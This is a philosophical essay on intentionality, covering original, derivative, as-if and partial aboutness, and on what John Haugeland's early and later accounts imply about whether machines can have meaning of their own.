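# Derivative, as-if and partial intentionality, and what Haugeland's account implies for machines

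## What it is for something to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. A belief that Paris is crowded, a street map of Paris and a film set there are all about Paris, but the city itself is not about anything. In *Intentionality*, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland (1987) draw the same distinction between beliefs about icebergs and icebergs themselves. Their rough list of things with intentionality includes beliefs, desires, hopes, dreams and perceptions, as well as headlines, charts and computer programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* calls what a state represents its content. For example, someone who thinks that snow is white has a thought with the content that snow is white.

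The English word "intentionality" is misleading, because intentionality has no special connection to intending. Medieval philosophers took the term from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, and Franz Brentano revived it in 1874. An intention to finish an article by Friday has intentionality because it is about the article. But Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that intentions are one example among many and no more central than beliefs.

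Some cases are harder to place than a belief about Paris. The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon, but according to Dennett and Haugeland this is only because it has a role in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate them. Similarly, a blue line on a map seems to stand for a river because mapmakers and readers take it that way. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, which closes a circuit and turns on the heating. It is much less obvious whether anything inside the thermostat is about the temperature, and if so in what way, though people readily say that it "senses the cold".

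### Why aboutness is puzzling

Oddly, a thought or desire can be about something that doesn't exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond even though there has never been one, and chemists once had beliefs about phlogiston, a substance they wrongly thought burning things gave off. Ordinary relations, by contrast, require their objects to exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar if he had not existed.

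Dennett and Haugeland deny that a belief in Poseidon is about an idea in the believer's mind, even though the idea exists and Poseidon does not. Anyone, including an atheist, can believe that there is an idea of Poseidon without believing in Poseidon. Nor does someone who wants the diamond want the idea of it, which they already have. And a belief that London is crowded is about the city, not anyone's idea of it. Brentano himself suspected that aboutness was only "quasi-relational". Philosophers still disagree over whether it is a relation at all, and Bourget and Mendelovici (2024) wrote *Is Intentionality a Relation* as a dialogue partly to explore where they differ.

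(Not every intentional state tolerates a missing object. Nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless Cicero did denounce him. But beliefs, desires and fears tolerate it easily.)

A thought also picks out its object in a particular way, such as under one name or description and not another. If I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anyone thinks. But a woman who hopes that Jones will marry her sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she doesn't know that both names refer to the same planet.

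Logicians call a sentence "intensional", with an s, when swapping two names for the same thing can change its truth. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm proposed that sentences with features like this report something with intentionality. This test works well for belief and desire, but it errs in both directions, so intensionality is at best a common sign of intentionality. Speaks observes that "the thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" reports a clear case of aboutness, yet seems to stay true under any such swap. Swapping names can also change the truth of statements about laws of nature, which need not concern aboutness at all.

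### Error and correctness conditions

The remaining oddity is that a representation can be wrong. Suppose someone glances across a room and seems to see a red apple. If an apple is there, the experience is accurate. If the object is really a red lamp, to borrow an example from *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025), the experience is an illusion, but only because its content is that an apple is there. If its content were only that something red is there, the experience would be accurate.

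A correctness condition is what must be so for a representation to be correct. The belief that London is crowded is correct if London is crowded, and a street map is correct if the streets run as its lines show. A representation has its correctness condition whether or not the world meets it, so false beliefs have content just as true ones do. Something without a correctness condition cannot misrepresent, because there is no condition for it to fail to meet.

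Desires need a slightly different treatment, since a desire is not mistaken when the world fails to match it. Elizabeth Anscombe explained the difference with a shopping list. A shopper uses the list as instructions, so if the wrong things end up in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake. A detective following the shopper may write the same words as a record, and if they don't match what is in the bag, the detective should correct the list. In both uses, the bag must contain certain things for it to match the list. The uses differ in whether the list or the bag should be changed when the two don't match. Belief resembles the detective's list and desire resembles the shopper's.

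In a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland briefly explained why error matters so much. He held that asking how anything can be about anything is ultimately asking how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong about things, where the difference depends on the things themselves. Calling a state a success would mean nothing if the state could never fail.

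Paul Grice noted that smoke means fire in a "natural" sense, and Fred Dretske later built a theory of information on such lawful connections. If there is no smoke without fire, then smoke carries information about fire and can never misrepresent. When a person takes mist for smoke, the mistake is the person's. The word "fire" can misrepresent, because someone can shout it where nothing is burning.

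A lawful connection also doesn't settle exactly what a state is about. The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes, if atmospheric pressure varied with temperature as a matter of law, the mercury would indicate pressure just as well. The correlation alone would not determine which of the two the mercury's height was about.

A lamp placed beside the thermostat warms its metal strip, so the heating stays off and the room gets cold. It's natural to say that the thermostat has got the temperature wrong. This counts as an error only because the thermostat was supposed to track the temperature of the room and not that of its own strip, which bent exactly as a strip at that temperature must. The purposes of the people who made and installed the thermostat settle what it was supposed to track. Much of the disagreement about intentionality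 is over what, if anything, plays that role for a mind.

Biological function is one candidate. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and can fail to, regardless of anyone's purposes. Ruth Millikan argued that having a function of this sort is necessary for representing anything. She did not think it was sufficient, and it isn't, since a heart is not about anything. Tyler Burge objected that failing at a biological function is a practical failure, which is different from inaccuracy. An animal that bolts from a harmless rustle has the facts wrong but may be safer as a result.

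Another possibility is that agreement among people sets the standard, so that a person uses a word wrongly by using it differently from everyone else. Haugeland thought that agreement could not fully explain what it is to be right. In a passage quoted in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, he said that an account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it cannot make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something.

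### Original, derivative, intrinsic and as-if

Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing else does. Sentences, maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples to the second claim. Speaks suggests that the best reply is to distinguish two ways of having intentionality.

A thing has derivative intentionality, which some authors call "derived", when it gets its aboutness from something else that already has it. The sentence about Napoleon gets its aboutness from the people who use it. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing does not get from something else that already has it. In these terms, Brentano's claim becomes the claim that only minds have original intentionality. In the 2006 interview, Haugeland said he introduced the two terms so that philosophers could state that assumption, ask whether it was defensible and look for alternatives.

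John Searle drew his lines a little differently. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), compares three remarks:

- "I am now thirsty", from someone who has had nothing to drink all day
- "My lawn is thirsty", about grass that nobody has watered for a week
- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'"

In Searle's terms, the thirsty speaker has intrinsic intentionality, which is aboutness that belongs to a mental state itself, regardless of what any observer thinks. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, because people talk as if it had beliefs or aims when it has none. The French sentence really means something, but its meaning comes from French speakers, so its intentionality is derived.

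Derivative and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse because both depend on people, but only a thing with derivative intentionality actually has meaning. The position of a fuel gauge's needle is about the amount of fuel in the tank, and Speaks lists it among his ordinary examples of aboutness. A driver who says the gauge "knows" the tank is low is using as-if talk. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) blurs this distinction by defining derived intentionality as aboutness that outside agents, users or interpretive practices attribute to a system, with a thermometer as the example. Taken literally, that definition would also cover the "thirsty" lawn, since people attribute thirst to it.

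"Original" and "intrinsic" are not obviously the same either. "Original" concerns where a thing's aboutness comes from, while "intrinsic" concerns whether the thing has it independently of observers. Beasley's *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality* describes a view on which the two could differ. This view, set out by Haugeland in a 1990 paper and by Robert Brandom in 1994, places original intentionality in the shared linguistic practices of a community. If that view is right, the practices do not borrow their aboutness from anything further, yet no speaker's mental state has it in isolation from other speakers.

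Searle's word "intrinsic" has caused confusion because in everyday use it often means "not relational". For example, the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. Searle says he does not mean this and simply stipulates that intrinsic intentionality is "the real thing". Van Moer (2006) complained that many philosophers mix up the two terms and that the literature contained no strict definition of "intrinsic intentionality". Van Moer also thought that most of them had missed the possibility that a thing's intentionality might be partly intrinsic and partly relative to observers.

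### What "partial intentionality" could mean

The phrase "partial intentionality" has at least four possible meanings, and an argument about one of them may be worth nothing for another.

Partial intentionality could mean having less of a single property, as one room can be less warm than another. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, defends this kind of view, with a scale from weak to strong and no sharp cut-off. When some wild yeast detects that its glucose is running low, it starts building the resource-intensive machinery for digesting another sugar, galactose, before the glucose is gone. Sims counts this as weak intentionality, directed at conditions the cell is likely to meet. The response can even be mistaken, as when a small dip in glucose triggers it although the surroundings are rich in glucose. Human beliefs, which a person can hold without acting on them, are at the strong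 end.

A system could also meet some conditions for intentionality and not others. Suppose intentionality requires both a lawful connection with the thing represented and the possibility of misrepresenting it. A compass needle has a lawful connection with north, but if that is all there is to the needle, it cannot misrepresent north, so it meets only the first condition. The term "partial intentionality" fits this case best. Showing that the needle has a small amount of aboutness would take a further argument.

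A state's content is indeterminate when no fact settles which of several things the state is about. In the part of the Dennett and Haugeland article that he wrote alone, Dennett gives the example of a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. It also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from quarter stock. If the machine is moved to Panama, a quarter-balboa puts it into the same physical state that a quarter did. Nothing inside the machine determines whether that state is now a correct detection of a quarter-balboa or a mistaken detection of a quarter. Dennett says this depends on whether someone selected the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, and he allows that a change of job might bring a brief period of indeterminacy. During that period two contents would fit the state equally well, which is different from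 the state having content only to a slight degree or failing one of the conditions for having it.

Finally, "partial belief" is a standard term for a belief held with less than full confidence. Tang (2014), in *Intentionality and partial belief*, argues that certain causal and teleological theories of intentionality have difficulty accommodating such states. But a forecaster who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain in Paris tomorrow has a state that is wholly about rain in Paris. Whether a system's intentionality is partial depends on how much of the property it has, which conditions it meets or whether its content is settled, not on how confident the system is.

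## Haugeland's first account: borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

Haugeland's early discussion of original intentionality comes near the end of *Semantic Engines* (1981), an essay on why psychologists and AI researchers had come to think of minds as a kind of computer. There he asks whether a machine could have meaning of its own. Most of the essay is about how the marks inside a machine can mean anything at all, even in a borrowed way, and it puts tighter limits on borrowed meaning than people often assume.

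### Games whose pieces mean something

Haugeland starts with formal systems, which are like games in which players move tokens according to rules. The tokens, the starting position and the moves allowed in each position are enough to define a formal system. One of his examples is peg solitaire, which starts with a peg in every hole of a 33-hole board except the centre one. On each move, the player jumps one peg over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole and removes the neighbour. The aim is to finish with one peg, in the centre.

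The weather, the colour of the pegs and their price make no difference to which jumps are legal. It's always definite whether a peg is in a hole, and a player only has to check a finite number of things to know whether a move is allowed. Haugeland calls systems with these features digital.

A digital game can remain the same game even when its equipment changes drastically. Suppose a game uses two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a number. Every domino begins in the start basket except D4, which begins in the finish basket. A move takes three dominoes that form a run, such as B4, C4 and D4, and switches each to the other basket. It is legal if the middle domino and one of the others are in the start basket and the remaining one is in the finish basket. If the dominoes' labels match the holes on a peg solitaire board, this game is peg solitaire. Switching D2, D3 and D4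 at the start is the same move as jumping the peg in hole D2 over the peg in D3 and into D4.

In Haugeland's view, a computer is an automatic formal system, a physical device that makes the moves by itself. He adds that a chess program can follow its rules flawlessly and still play terribly, because many of the rules are only rules of thumb, such as never trading a queen for a pawn. Whether the program has made a mistake therefore depends on the result one has in mind. It may have made none in applying its rules but dozens if the aim is to win.

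So far none of the tokens means anything. A peg isn't about anything, and neither are the formulas of algebra considered purely as a formal system. An interpretation gives tokens meaning by systematically specifying what they stand for. Under the usual interpretation of arithmetic, "2 + 2 = 4" makes a claim about numbers. The usual rules also preserve truth, so a machine that starts from true formulas and just follows the rules will print only truths, even though no step depends on what the tokens mean. Haugeland calls such a machine a "semantic engine", a term he borrows from Dennett.

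The idea of a semantic engine appeals to theorists of mind because it seems to remove an old difficulty. What it is reasonable to conclude from a thought depends on what the thought means, so applying the rules of reasoning seems to require something in the head that understands the thoughts. But that something would be a little person, whose own thinking would need explaining. A semantic engine reasons correctly without one.

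### The cipher

Not every assignment of meanings counts as an interpretation. Haugeland shows why with a puzzle in which someone finds a machine that prints the six strings in the left-hand column below.

| Output | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| =61=040 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
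| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Read in the ordinary way, the output is what Haugeland calls "arithmetic salad". But the ordinary reading is only one possibility, since the outputs might be in a code in which "1" doesn't stand for one. There are fifteen tokens, the ten digits and five signs. Even if a codebreaker only shuffles the ordinary meanings among those tokens, there are 15! ways to do it, or 15 × 14 × 13 and so on down to 1, which comes to 1,307,674,368,000. Haugeland tries two of them:

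| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | + | − | × | ÷ | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme | = | + | − | × | ÷ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second scheme | = | ÷ | × | − | + | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both schemes make "1" the equals sign. A codebreaker would probably start there, since every equation needs an equals sign and "1" is the only token that appears in all six lines. The schemes differ on other tokens. Translated token by token under the first scheme, the third line, =÷3−1−8, becomes 98 − 6 = 62. This has the form of an equation but is false, as are the other five translations. Under the second scheme, the same line becomes 12 × 4 = 48, which is true, and so are the other five.

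Almost everyone will think the second scheme is the right one, and Haugeland gives reasons for trusting this reaction. The marks themselves don't favour any scheme, so a person needs a reason to choose one over the trillion others. The second scheme stands out because it makes every line true, which few schemes do. It also lets people learn arithmetic from the output and predict the output from arithmetic. Suppose the machine has printed 7401 and is about to complete the line. The first scheme translates this as "1 × 4 =", which doesn't help predict the next token because the scheme's translations are false at random. The second translates it as "9 − 6 =", so the next token should be the one that stands for three, which is "×".

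His most important reason is that to interpret something is to make sense of it. If one line in a hundred were false, we would naturally call that line a meaningful mistake. But if the lines are false constantly and at random, there's no longer any reason to regard them as claims about numbers, so they aren't even false claims. This fits the earlier point that a representation can be wrong. A system can get particular things wrong, but only if it gets enough right for its tokens to be about those things.

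The randomness matters as much as the falsehood. A clock that runs exactly ten minutes fast is never right, yet anyone who knows about the error can read the correct time from it. Its hands are clearly about the time. If the hands jumped around at random, a person who found the clock with no idea who had made it would have no grounds for saying that they represented anything. (A clockmaker might still say that the hands gave the wrong time, because they were meant to show it. But the cipher machine is simply found, so there's no maker to ask.)

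### Making sense without being true

Outside mathematics, truth can't be the whole test of making sense. Questions, orders and most jokes are neither true nor false, and a true remark can be idiotic in context. Haugeland says there's no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and he doubts that a precise definition is possible. But he describes several conditions that an interpreted system has to meet well enough, though it may break each one occasionally.

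One condition is rationality. The system should readily produce the obvious consequences of what it already has on record, and it should tend to remove conflicts among its tokens. Another condition is reliable contact with the world through devices that serve as senses and muscles. If a sensor adds the same token to the system whenever a rabbit runs past, it is probably a bad interpretation to say that the token reports a flaming giraffe. Likewise, a token interpreted as a decision to do something should normally lead the system to do it.

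If the system is supposed to be conversing, its replies must also be cooperative, roughly in Paul Grice's sense. A system asked for the capital of Illinois might sensibly reply "It is Springfield" or "I don't know". "It is Chicago" is false, but Haugeland thinks it makes much more sense than an irrelevant truth such as "2 + 7 = 9". He also borrows a condition from J. L. Austin, that a speaker must be in a position to do what the words are supposed to do. Nobody can properly offer to sell Mars or propose marriage to their own spouse. A system that broke this condition a few times would look foolish or dishonest, but one that ignored it altogether would not be making sense.

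Haugeland says cooperativeness is "clearly a matter of degree". Rationality and reliable sensing seem to be too. So an interpretation of a conversing machine can fit it more or less well, although every line of the cipher is either true or false. Haugeland called the lack of a clear-cut standard for such interpretations one of the deepest challenges facing cognitive science.

### The hollow shell and the poor substitute

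Suppose an engineer builds a machine that makes excellent sense by all of these standards. Some people will say that it still doesn't understand anything, because it lacks some further ingredient. Haugeland calls this the "hollow shell" strategy. He contrasts it with the "poor substitute" strategy, which denies that anyone will ever get a semantic engine to behave that well. He compares the first to saying that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like, and the second to saying that there's no way to make coal tar taste like wine.

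The obvious candidate for the missing ingredient is consciousness. Haugeland admits that cognitive science had shed almost no light on it, but points out that nobody else had much to say either. If no one knows what consciousness is, it's hard to be confident that understanding requires it, or that a large enough semantic engine would never have it. He grants that these doubts may seem perverse.

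His next candidate is original intentionality. The objection is that a computer's tokens, like smoke signals and writing, mean something only because people give them meaning. Haugeland, speaking for the objector, says bluntly that they mean only what people say they mean. The cipher shows that this is too strong, because by Haugeland's standard, someone who found the machine and announced that its output followed the first scheme would not be interpreting it at all. Still, limits on which meanings people can give the tokens don't show that the tokens already had a meaning.

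Haugeland replies by asking what original intentionality could consist in. If magical answers are ruled out, he thinks it must depend on whether the object has a suitable structure or suitable dispositions in relation to its surroundings. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack and change them when it met contrary evidence, so it's hard to see what would be unsuitable about its dispositions. No one credits a book with the opinions printed in it, partly because nothing the book does depends on them. In the robot's case, everything suggests that the opinions are its own.

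Many cases fall in between. Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia loaded into a computer, with its index turned into a system for answering typed questions. The system's only goal is the artificial one of answering correctly, and most people would say that it's just a tool whose meaning comes from its users, though a naive user might think a person was answering. A chess program has states that represent the position on the board, and it acts on them, but it can't defend an opinion about anything. Haugeland's reply is about a robot that does everything, so it leaves open what to say about machines that do only some of it.

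I think the reply is also incomplete, even for the perfect robot. Perfect behaviour guarantees suitable dispositions, but Haugeland has allowed that structure might matter too, and two machines could behave alike while working differently inside. History might also matter, as it does on Millikan's view that representing requires a function. An object's present behaviour doesn't settle how it came to have that function. The reply is best read as challenging the objector to say exactly what the robot lacks.

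Haugeland's last candidate is caring. On this view, a system can't really mean anything by its words unless it has a stake in them. He answers in the same way as before. If a robot seemed sympathetic, disappointed and embarrassed at the right moments, it would be very difficult to insist that it was an unfeeling lump of metal, especially if saying so appeared to hurt its feelings.

These candidates may be less separate than they look in the list. Bourget (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, argues that all possible conscious states are underived intentional states and vice versa. If that's right, saying that the robot lacks consciousness and saying that it lacks original intentionality are the same objection. Haugeland's point that nobody understands consciousness would then also apply to original intentionality, and his robot would need to be conscious for its opinions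 to be its own.

Haugeland returned to the subject in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. The AI pioneer John McCarthy quoted and disputed several passages in a draft *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987). In one, Haugeland says that if whatever manipulates the symbols pays no attention to their meanings, then the manipulations can't be reasoning. McCarthy asked whether a pocket calculator pays attention to the meanings of numbers. He added that requiring attention to meaning at every step leads to an infinite regress, so at some point the logic has to be part of the machinery. In another passage, Haugeland mentions a fact that inclines us to suppose that people understand their thoughts, "whereas paper and floating magnets are utterly oblivious". This is close to the 1981 contrast between the robot and the book.

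McCarthy dismissed hollow-shell arguments because he thought that anyone who denies intelligence to a machine that can pass for a person is relying on a standard that isn't empirical, which leaves little room for scientific debate with them. But the wine comparison suggests that he dismissed them too quickly. Whether a drink came from grapes or coal tar is an empirical question, even if no one can taste the difference. Likewise, an objector who says what the machine lacks and how to check for it isn't being unscientific.

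Haugeland thought the poor substitute strategy was much more likely to succeed. Computers did well where the relevant considerations were few and well defined, as in chess, and it was an open question whether everyday good sense was the same sort of thing. In his 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, he illustrated the difficulty with Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator knows that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so "pen" must mean a playpen. But if the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny. A program could store the sizes of all these things and still have no way to work out that size was relevant. Haugeland called the results of a generation's work on this problem "never better than dismal".

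That evidence was about programs built from explicit facts and rules. It is now less convincing as evidence about computers in general, because language models routinely handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. So the hollow shell objection, which Haugeland thought was the weaker of the two, matters more now than when he wrote.

None of this commits Haugeland to the view that only minds have original intentionality. He drew the distinction partly so that this view could be questioned. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) even listed him among his allies against original intentionality. In his later work, Haugeland requires a commitment to getting things right, which the perfect robot's behaviour may not supply.

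### What "derived" could mean

Horst (1996) argues in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* that "derived intentionality" is ambiguous in the work of Searle and Kenneth Sayre. Calling a thing's intentionality derived could be a claim about how the thing came to have its meaning, or about what it is for the thing to have meaning at all.

Horst defines the causal version as follows. Something, X, has a semantic property P derivatively if and only if:

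- X has P
- something other than X also has P
- the other thing's having P is at least part of the cause of X's having P

On the causal version, sentences and beliefs have the same property but get it in different ways. Horst thinks Searle and Sayre show only that certain familiar symbols, such as inscriptions and the symbols in computers, borrow their meaning, not that every possible symbol must. Jerry Fodor, for example, agreed with Searle about written and spoken words but held that symbols in the brain get their meaning in some other way and pass it on to beliefs and desires. Horst concludes that the causal version puts a burden of proof on people like Fodor but does not refute them.

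The causal definition also misclassifies ordinary cases. Suppose a teacher believes that Napoleon was exiled to Elba and tells a pupil, who comes to believe it too. The teacher's belief is part of the cause of the pupil's belief having that content, so the pupil's belief counts as derivative, though hardly anyone would class it with a printed sentence. Conversely, a fuel gauge is a standard example of something with derivative intentionality, but the definition, taken literally, excludes it. When the needle points to a quarter, it represents the tank as a quarter full, but nobody need have had that thought before the needle moved, so no earlier state with that content caused the reading.

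Meaning seems to be borrowed when it depends on how people use and interpret something, not merely when someone else's thoughts caused it. The needle is about fuel because people built and read the gauge as a measure of fuel, whereas the pupil can go on thinking about Napoleon after the teacher has forgotten him. Likewise, even if engineers gave a robot its information, that wouldn't by itself show that the robot's opinions were borrowed, just as schooling doesn't show that a pupil's are.

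Horst's other version fits this better. He explains it with Aristotle's observation that "healthy" means different things when applied to people and to food. A healthy person is in good health, while healthy food contributes to a person's good health. Someone who thought that broccoli contained health, which people absorbed by eating it, would have misunderstood the word. Perhaps "meaningful" works like this too. Calling a thought meaningful would describe the thought, while calling a sentence meaningful would indirectly say something about the people who use it.

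This would be a serious problem for anyone who explains thoughts by appeal to meaningful symbols in the head. If a symbol's meaning consists in what somebody takes it to mean, the explanation is circular. Horst thinks that neither Searle nor Sayre fully worked out the objection, and that doing so requires a proper account of what symbols are.

It also assumes that the meaning of language is explained by the meaning of thought. Chisholm held this view in *The Primacy of the Intentional*. On this view, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. But Chisholm reported that most contemporary philosophers of language explained the aboutness of thought by the reference of words. On their view, thoughts rather than words would be meaningful in the secondary sense.

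Haugeland's wording fits the causal version better. In 2006 he described derivative intentionality as conferred on something by something else that "already has it", which suggests that both have the same property. His defence of the robot also makes more sense on this version, since he asks whether a machine could have for itself what people have. But the objector in the 1981 essay, who says that a computer's tokens mean only what people say they do, seems closer to the conceptual version.

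The philosopher David Cole argues against the category in *Against Derived Intentionality*. He begins by observing that things as different as beliefs, sentences, paintings and signs all have content. If they have it in the same sense, the comparison with healthy food fails. There is some support for the idea that they do. A map that shows a street where there isn't one is wrong for the same reason as a tourist who believes the street is there. But the map could share a correctness condition with the tourist's belief and still depend on people for having one, and Cole's list of examples doesn't settle whether it does.

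*Singular Experiences* proposes that a perceptual experience has both original and derivative content. The original content comes with what the experience is like and doesn't involve any particular object in the world, whereas the derivative content does. On that view, part of what a person's experience represents is derivative, so finding derivative content in a machine wouldn't by itself set the machine apart from people.

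### Whether borrowed meaning can be partial

Meaning that people confer can be incomplete, but it matters what is incomplete about it. Horst distinguishes four things people might mean when they say that a mark has an interpretation: a linguistic convention gives it one, its author intended one, a reader took it to have one, or some possible scheme would give it one. The last condition is easily met, since each of the trillion schemes assigns something to the cipher's tokens. Haugeland's requirement that the result make sense rules out most of these schemes.

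Suppose a plaque once said "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", but the weather has worn away the first word. The mason intended a complete claim, but a visitor who sees "was exiled to Elba" can't tell who was exiled. By the conventions of English, the surviving words mean what they always did, so it would be misleading to say that the plaque has a faint meaning. But together the words no longer make a claim that could be true or false. The plaque therefore has an interpretation in some of Horst's senses and lacks a complete one in others.

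Algebra is incomplete in a similar way by design. Haugeland describes most mathematical systems as "only partially interpreted", because they leave some tokens as variables for the user to fill in. The other tokens again have their full meaning. In "x + 2 = 5", the numerals and signs mean what they usually do, but the formula isn't true or false until somebody says what x is. The rules preserve truth whatever x is, so the step to "x = 3" is valid.

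A code with two workable readings is different, and Haugeland's own cipher is one. In the second scheme, "+" stands for five and "0" for six. If we swap these two values and leave everything else alone, four of the six lines don't change, because they contain neither token. The other two, the fourth and fifth, become 10 = 15 − 5 and 6 = 4 + 7 − 5, which are both true. So the six lines don't determine whether "0" means six or five.

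More output could settle whether "0" means five or six. On the original second scheme, 7401 means "9 − 6 =", so the next token should be "×", which stands for three. On the altered scheme, it means "9 − 5 =", so the next token should be "−", which stands for four. If the machine breaks down before completing the line, its built-in rules might still determine what it would have printed. A designer's notes might also record which code the designer had in mind. But if there were only the six printed lines, with no designer and no further facts about the machine, nothing would favour one reading over the other. The meaning of "0" would then be indeterminate between five and six, which isn't the same as "0" having half a meaning. The other tokens would be unaffected.

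Borrowed meaning may also come in degrees. A family invents a word, their friends pick it up, and eventually a whole town uses it. There may be no particular day on which the word became part of the town's dialect, because a convention can be more or less established. Haugeland's test has no sharp boundary either. There could be a long series of worse and worse calculators between one that makes the odd mistake and one that prints random digits, and he gives no threshold at which their output stops being about numbers. The series alone doesn't show whether the output is about numbers to a lesser and lesser degree, or whether there are only borderline cases in which it's unclear if the output is about numbers at all.

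Drawing conclusions about original intentionality from any of these cases would be risky. When a plaque or a code is incomplete, people can describe what is missing by referring to an author's intention or a community's habits, and they normally assume that those people's thoughts have definite content. With original intentionality, there is no other author to refer to. If a mind's thoughts were incomplete or indeterminate, the explanation would have to come from whatever gives thoughts their content.

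## Haugeland's later account: why computers and animals fall short

In 1981 Haugeland found it hard to say what a perfectly behaved robot would lack, but he later decided that it was responsibility. Suppose Ann says that the cat is in the garden and then hears it miaow upstairs. If she means what she says, she can't ignore the conflict, because she must have got something wrong. Haugeland came to think that nothing is genuinely about anything unless somebody cares about such conflicts and tries to resolve them. He thought that people do this but animals and computers don't.

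### Ersatz, ordinary and authentic

"As-if intentionality" is Searle's phrase. Haugeland's nearest term, "ersatz intentionality", covers different things. Searle's stock example is a dry lawn, and nobody predicts what a lawn will do by working out what it believes. Haugeland's term is for things like a hunting cat or a chess computer, which respond to information and pursue goals. People can often predict what they will do by asking what a rational agent with the same information and goals would do, a method Dennett calls the intentional stance. Haugeland accepts that the method works but denies that its success shows that the cat or the computer understands what it is dealing with.

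Dennett and Searle disagree about intentionality. In his 1992 essay *Understanding*, Haugeland set out to agree with both by keeping what seemed to him their most important insights and giving up a few others. On his later account, Dennett is right that the intentional stance picks out something useful in animals and machines, and Searle is right that this isn't enough for understanding.

Haugeland's *Authentic intentionality* (2002) starts from the claim that cognition presupposes intentionality. In that essay he keeps the distinction between original and derivative and draws a second one, between authentic, ordinary and ersatz, which is about what kind of responsibility, if any, lies behind a thing's aboutness. He calls authentic and ordinary intentionality "genuine", so "authentic" doesn't simply mean "real". His terms apply to some typical cases as follows:

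| Case | Haugeland's term |
|---|---|
| A printed sentence about Napoleon | Derivative |
| A cat stalking a bird, or a robot finding its way round a room | Ersatz |
| A chemist trying to find out why a measurement disagrees with the theory | Ordinary |
| A chemist facing the possibility that the whole theory has to go | Authentic |

Two of these terms can apply to a single machine. If a weather program prints "Rain tomorrow", the words have derivative intentionality, because people use English to talk about rain. The program's own handling of its data has at most ersatz intentionality. The word "ersatz" also suggests that Haugeland means a substitute for the real thing, as acorn coffee is for coffee, rather than a weak form of it.

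### The birds that avoid yellow butterflies

Most of the argument for this is in a 1998 essay, "Truth and Rule-Following", where Haugeland asks what sort of rule people follow when they tell the truth. People can't consult every rule they follow. To apply a written rule, a person has to interpret it, and if interpreting always meant following another rule, nobody could ever begin. So people must comply with some rules directly. Haugeland argues that neither biology nor social custom, the obvious places to look for such rules, can explain truth.

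Haugeland's example against biology is an insect-eating species of bird. Toribio (2008) quotes and disputes the example in *Normativity*. The birds evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are safe, and they have a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow ones. Suppose a healthy bird, in good light, rejects a yellow butterfly that happens to be harmless. Haugeland says there are no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. He argues that the mechanism did what it does in any normal bird in normal conditions, so the response can mean only what normally triggers it, which is yellow, and this butterfly was yellow.

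The bird can't be wrong about yellow either, at least not in the way a person can. If it rejects an orange butterfly because its eyes are damaged, the mechanism has broken down. If it does so because the light is strange, the conditions aren't normal. On Haugeland's view, biology can't supply a case where a creature is working properly and still gets the facts wrong.

Toribio thinks it can. The birds use yellow as a sign of poison when they look for food, and the sign is right or wrong depending on whether it helps them find food safely. A bird that rejects a harmless butterfly loses a meal, and one that eats a rare poisonous orange butterfly may die. Something has gone wrong in both cases, although neither bird is malfunctioning. Toribio compares this to a person who falls because an optical illusion makes the twelve steps outside the house look like ten. The person's eyes and brain are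 working properly, but the person has still misrepresented the steps.

Toribio calls these cases "mindless misrepresentation" because nobody is to blame for them, and contrasts them with the case of Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learnt from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Joe can properly be asked for his reasons, and he should have done better. Toribio compares the difference to one in criminal law, where a sane person who does something forbidden through excusable ignorance may not be guilty. On this view, biological theories can explain how birds misrepresent things but can't explain Joe's kind of mistake.

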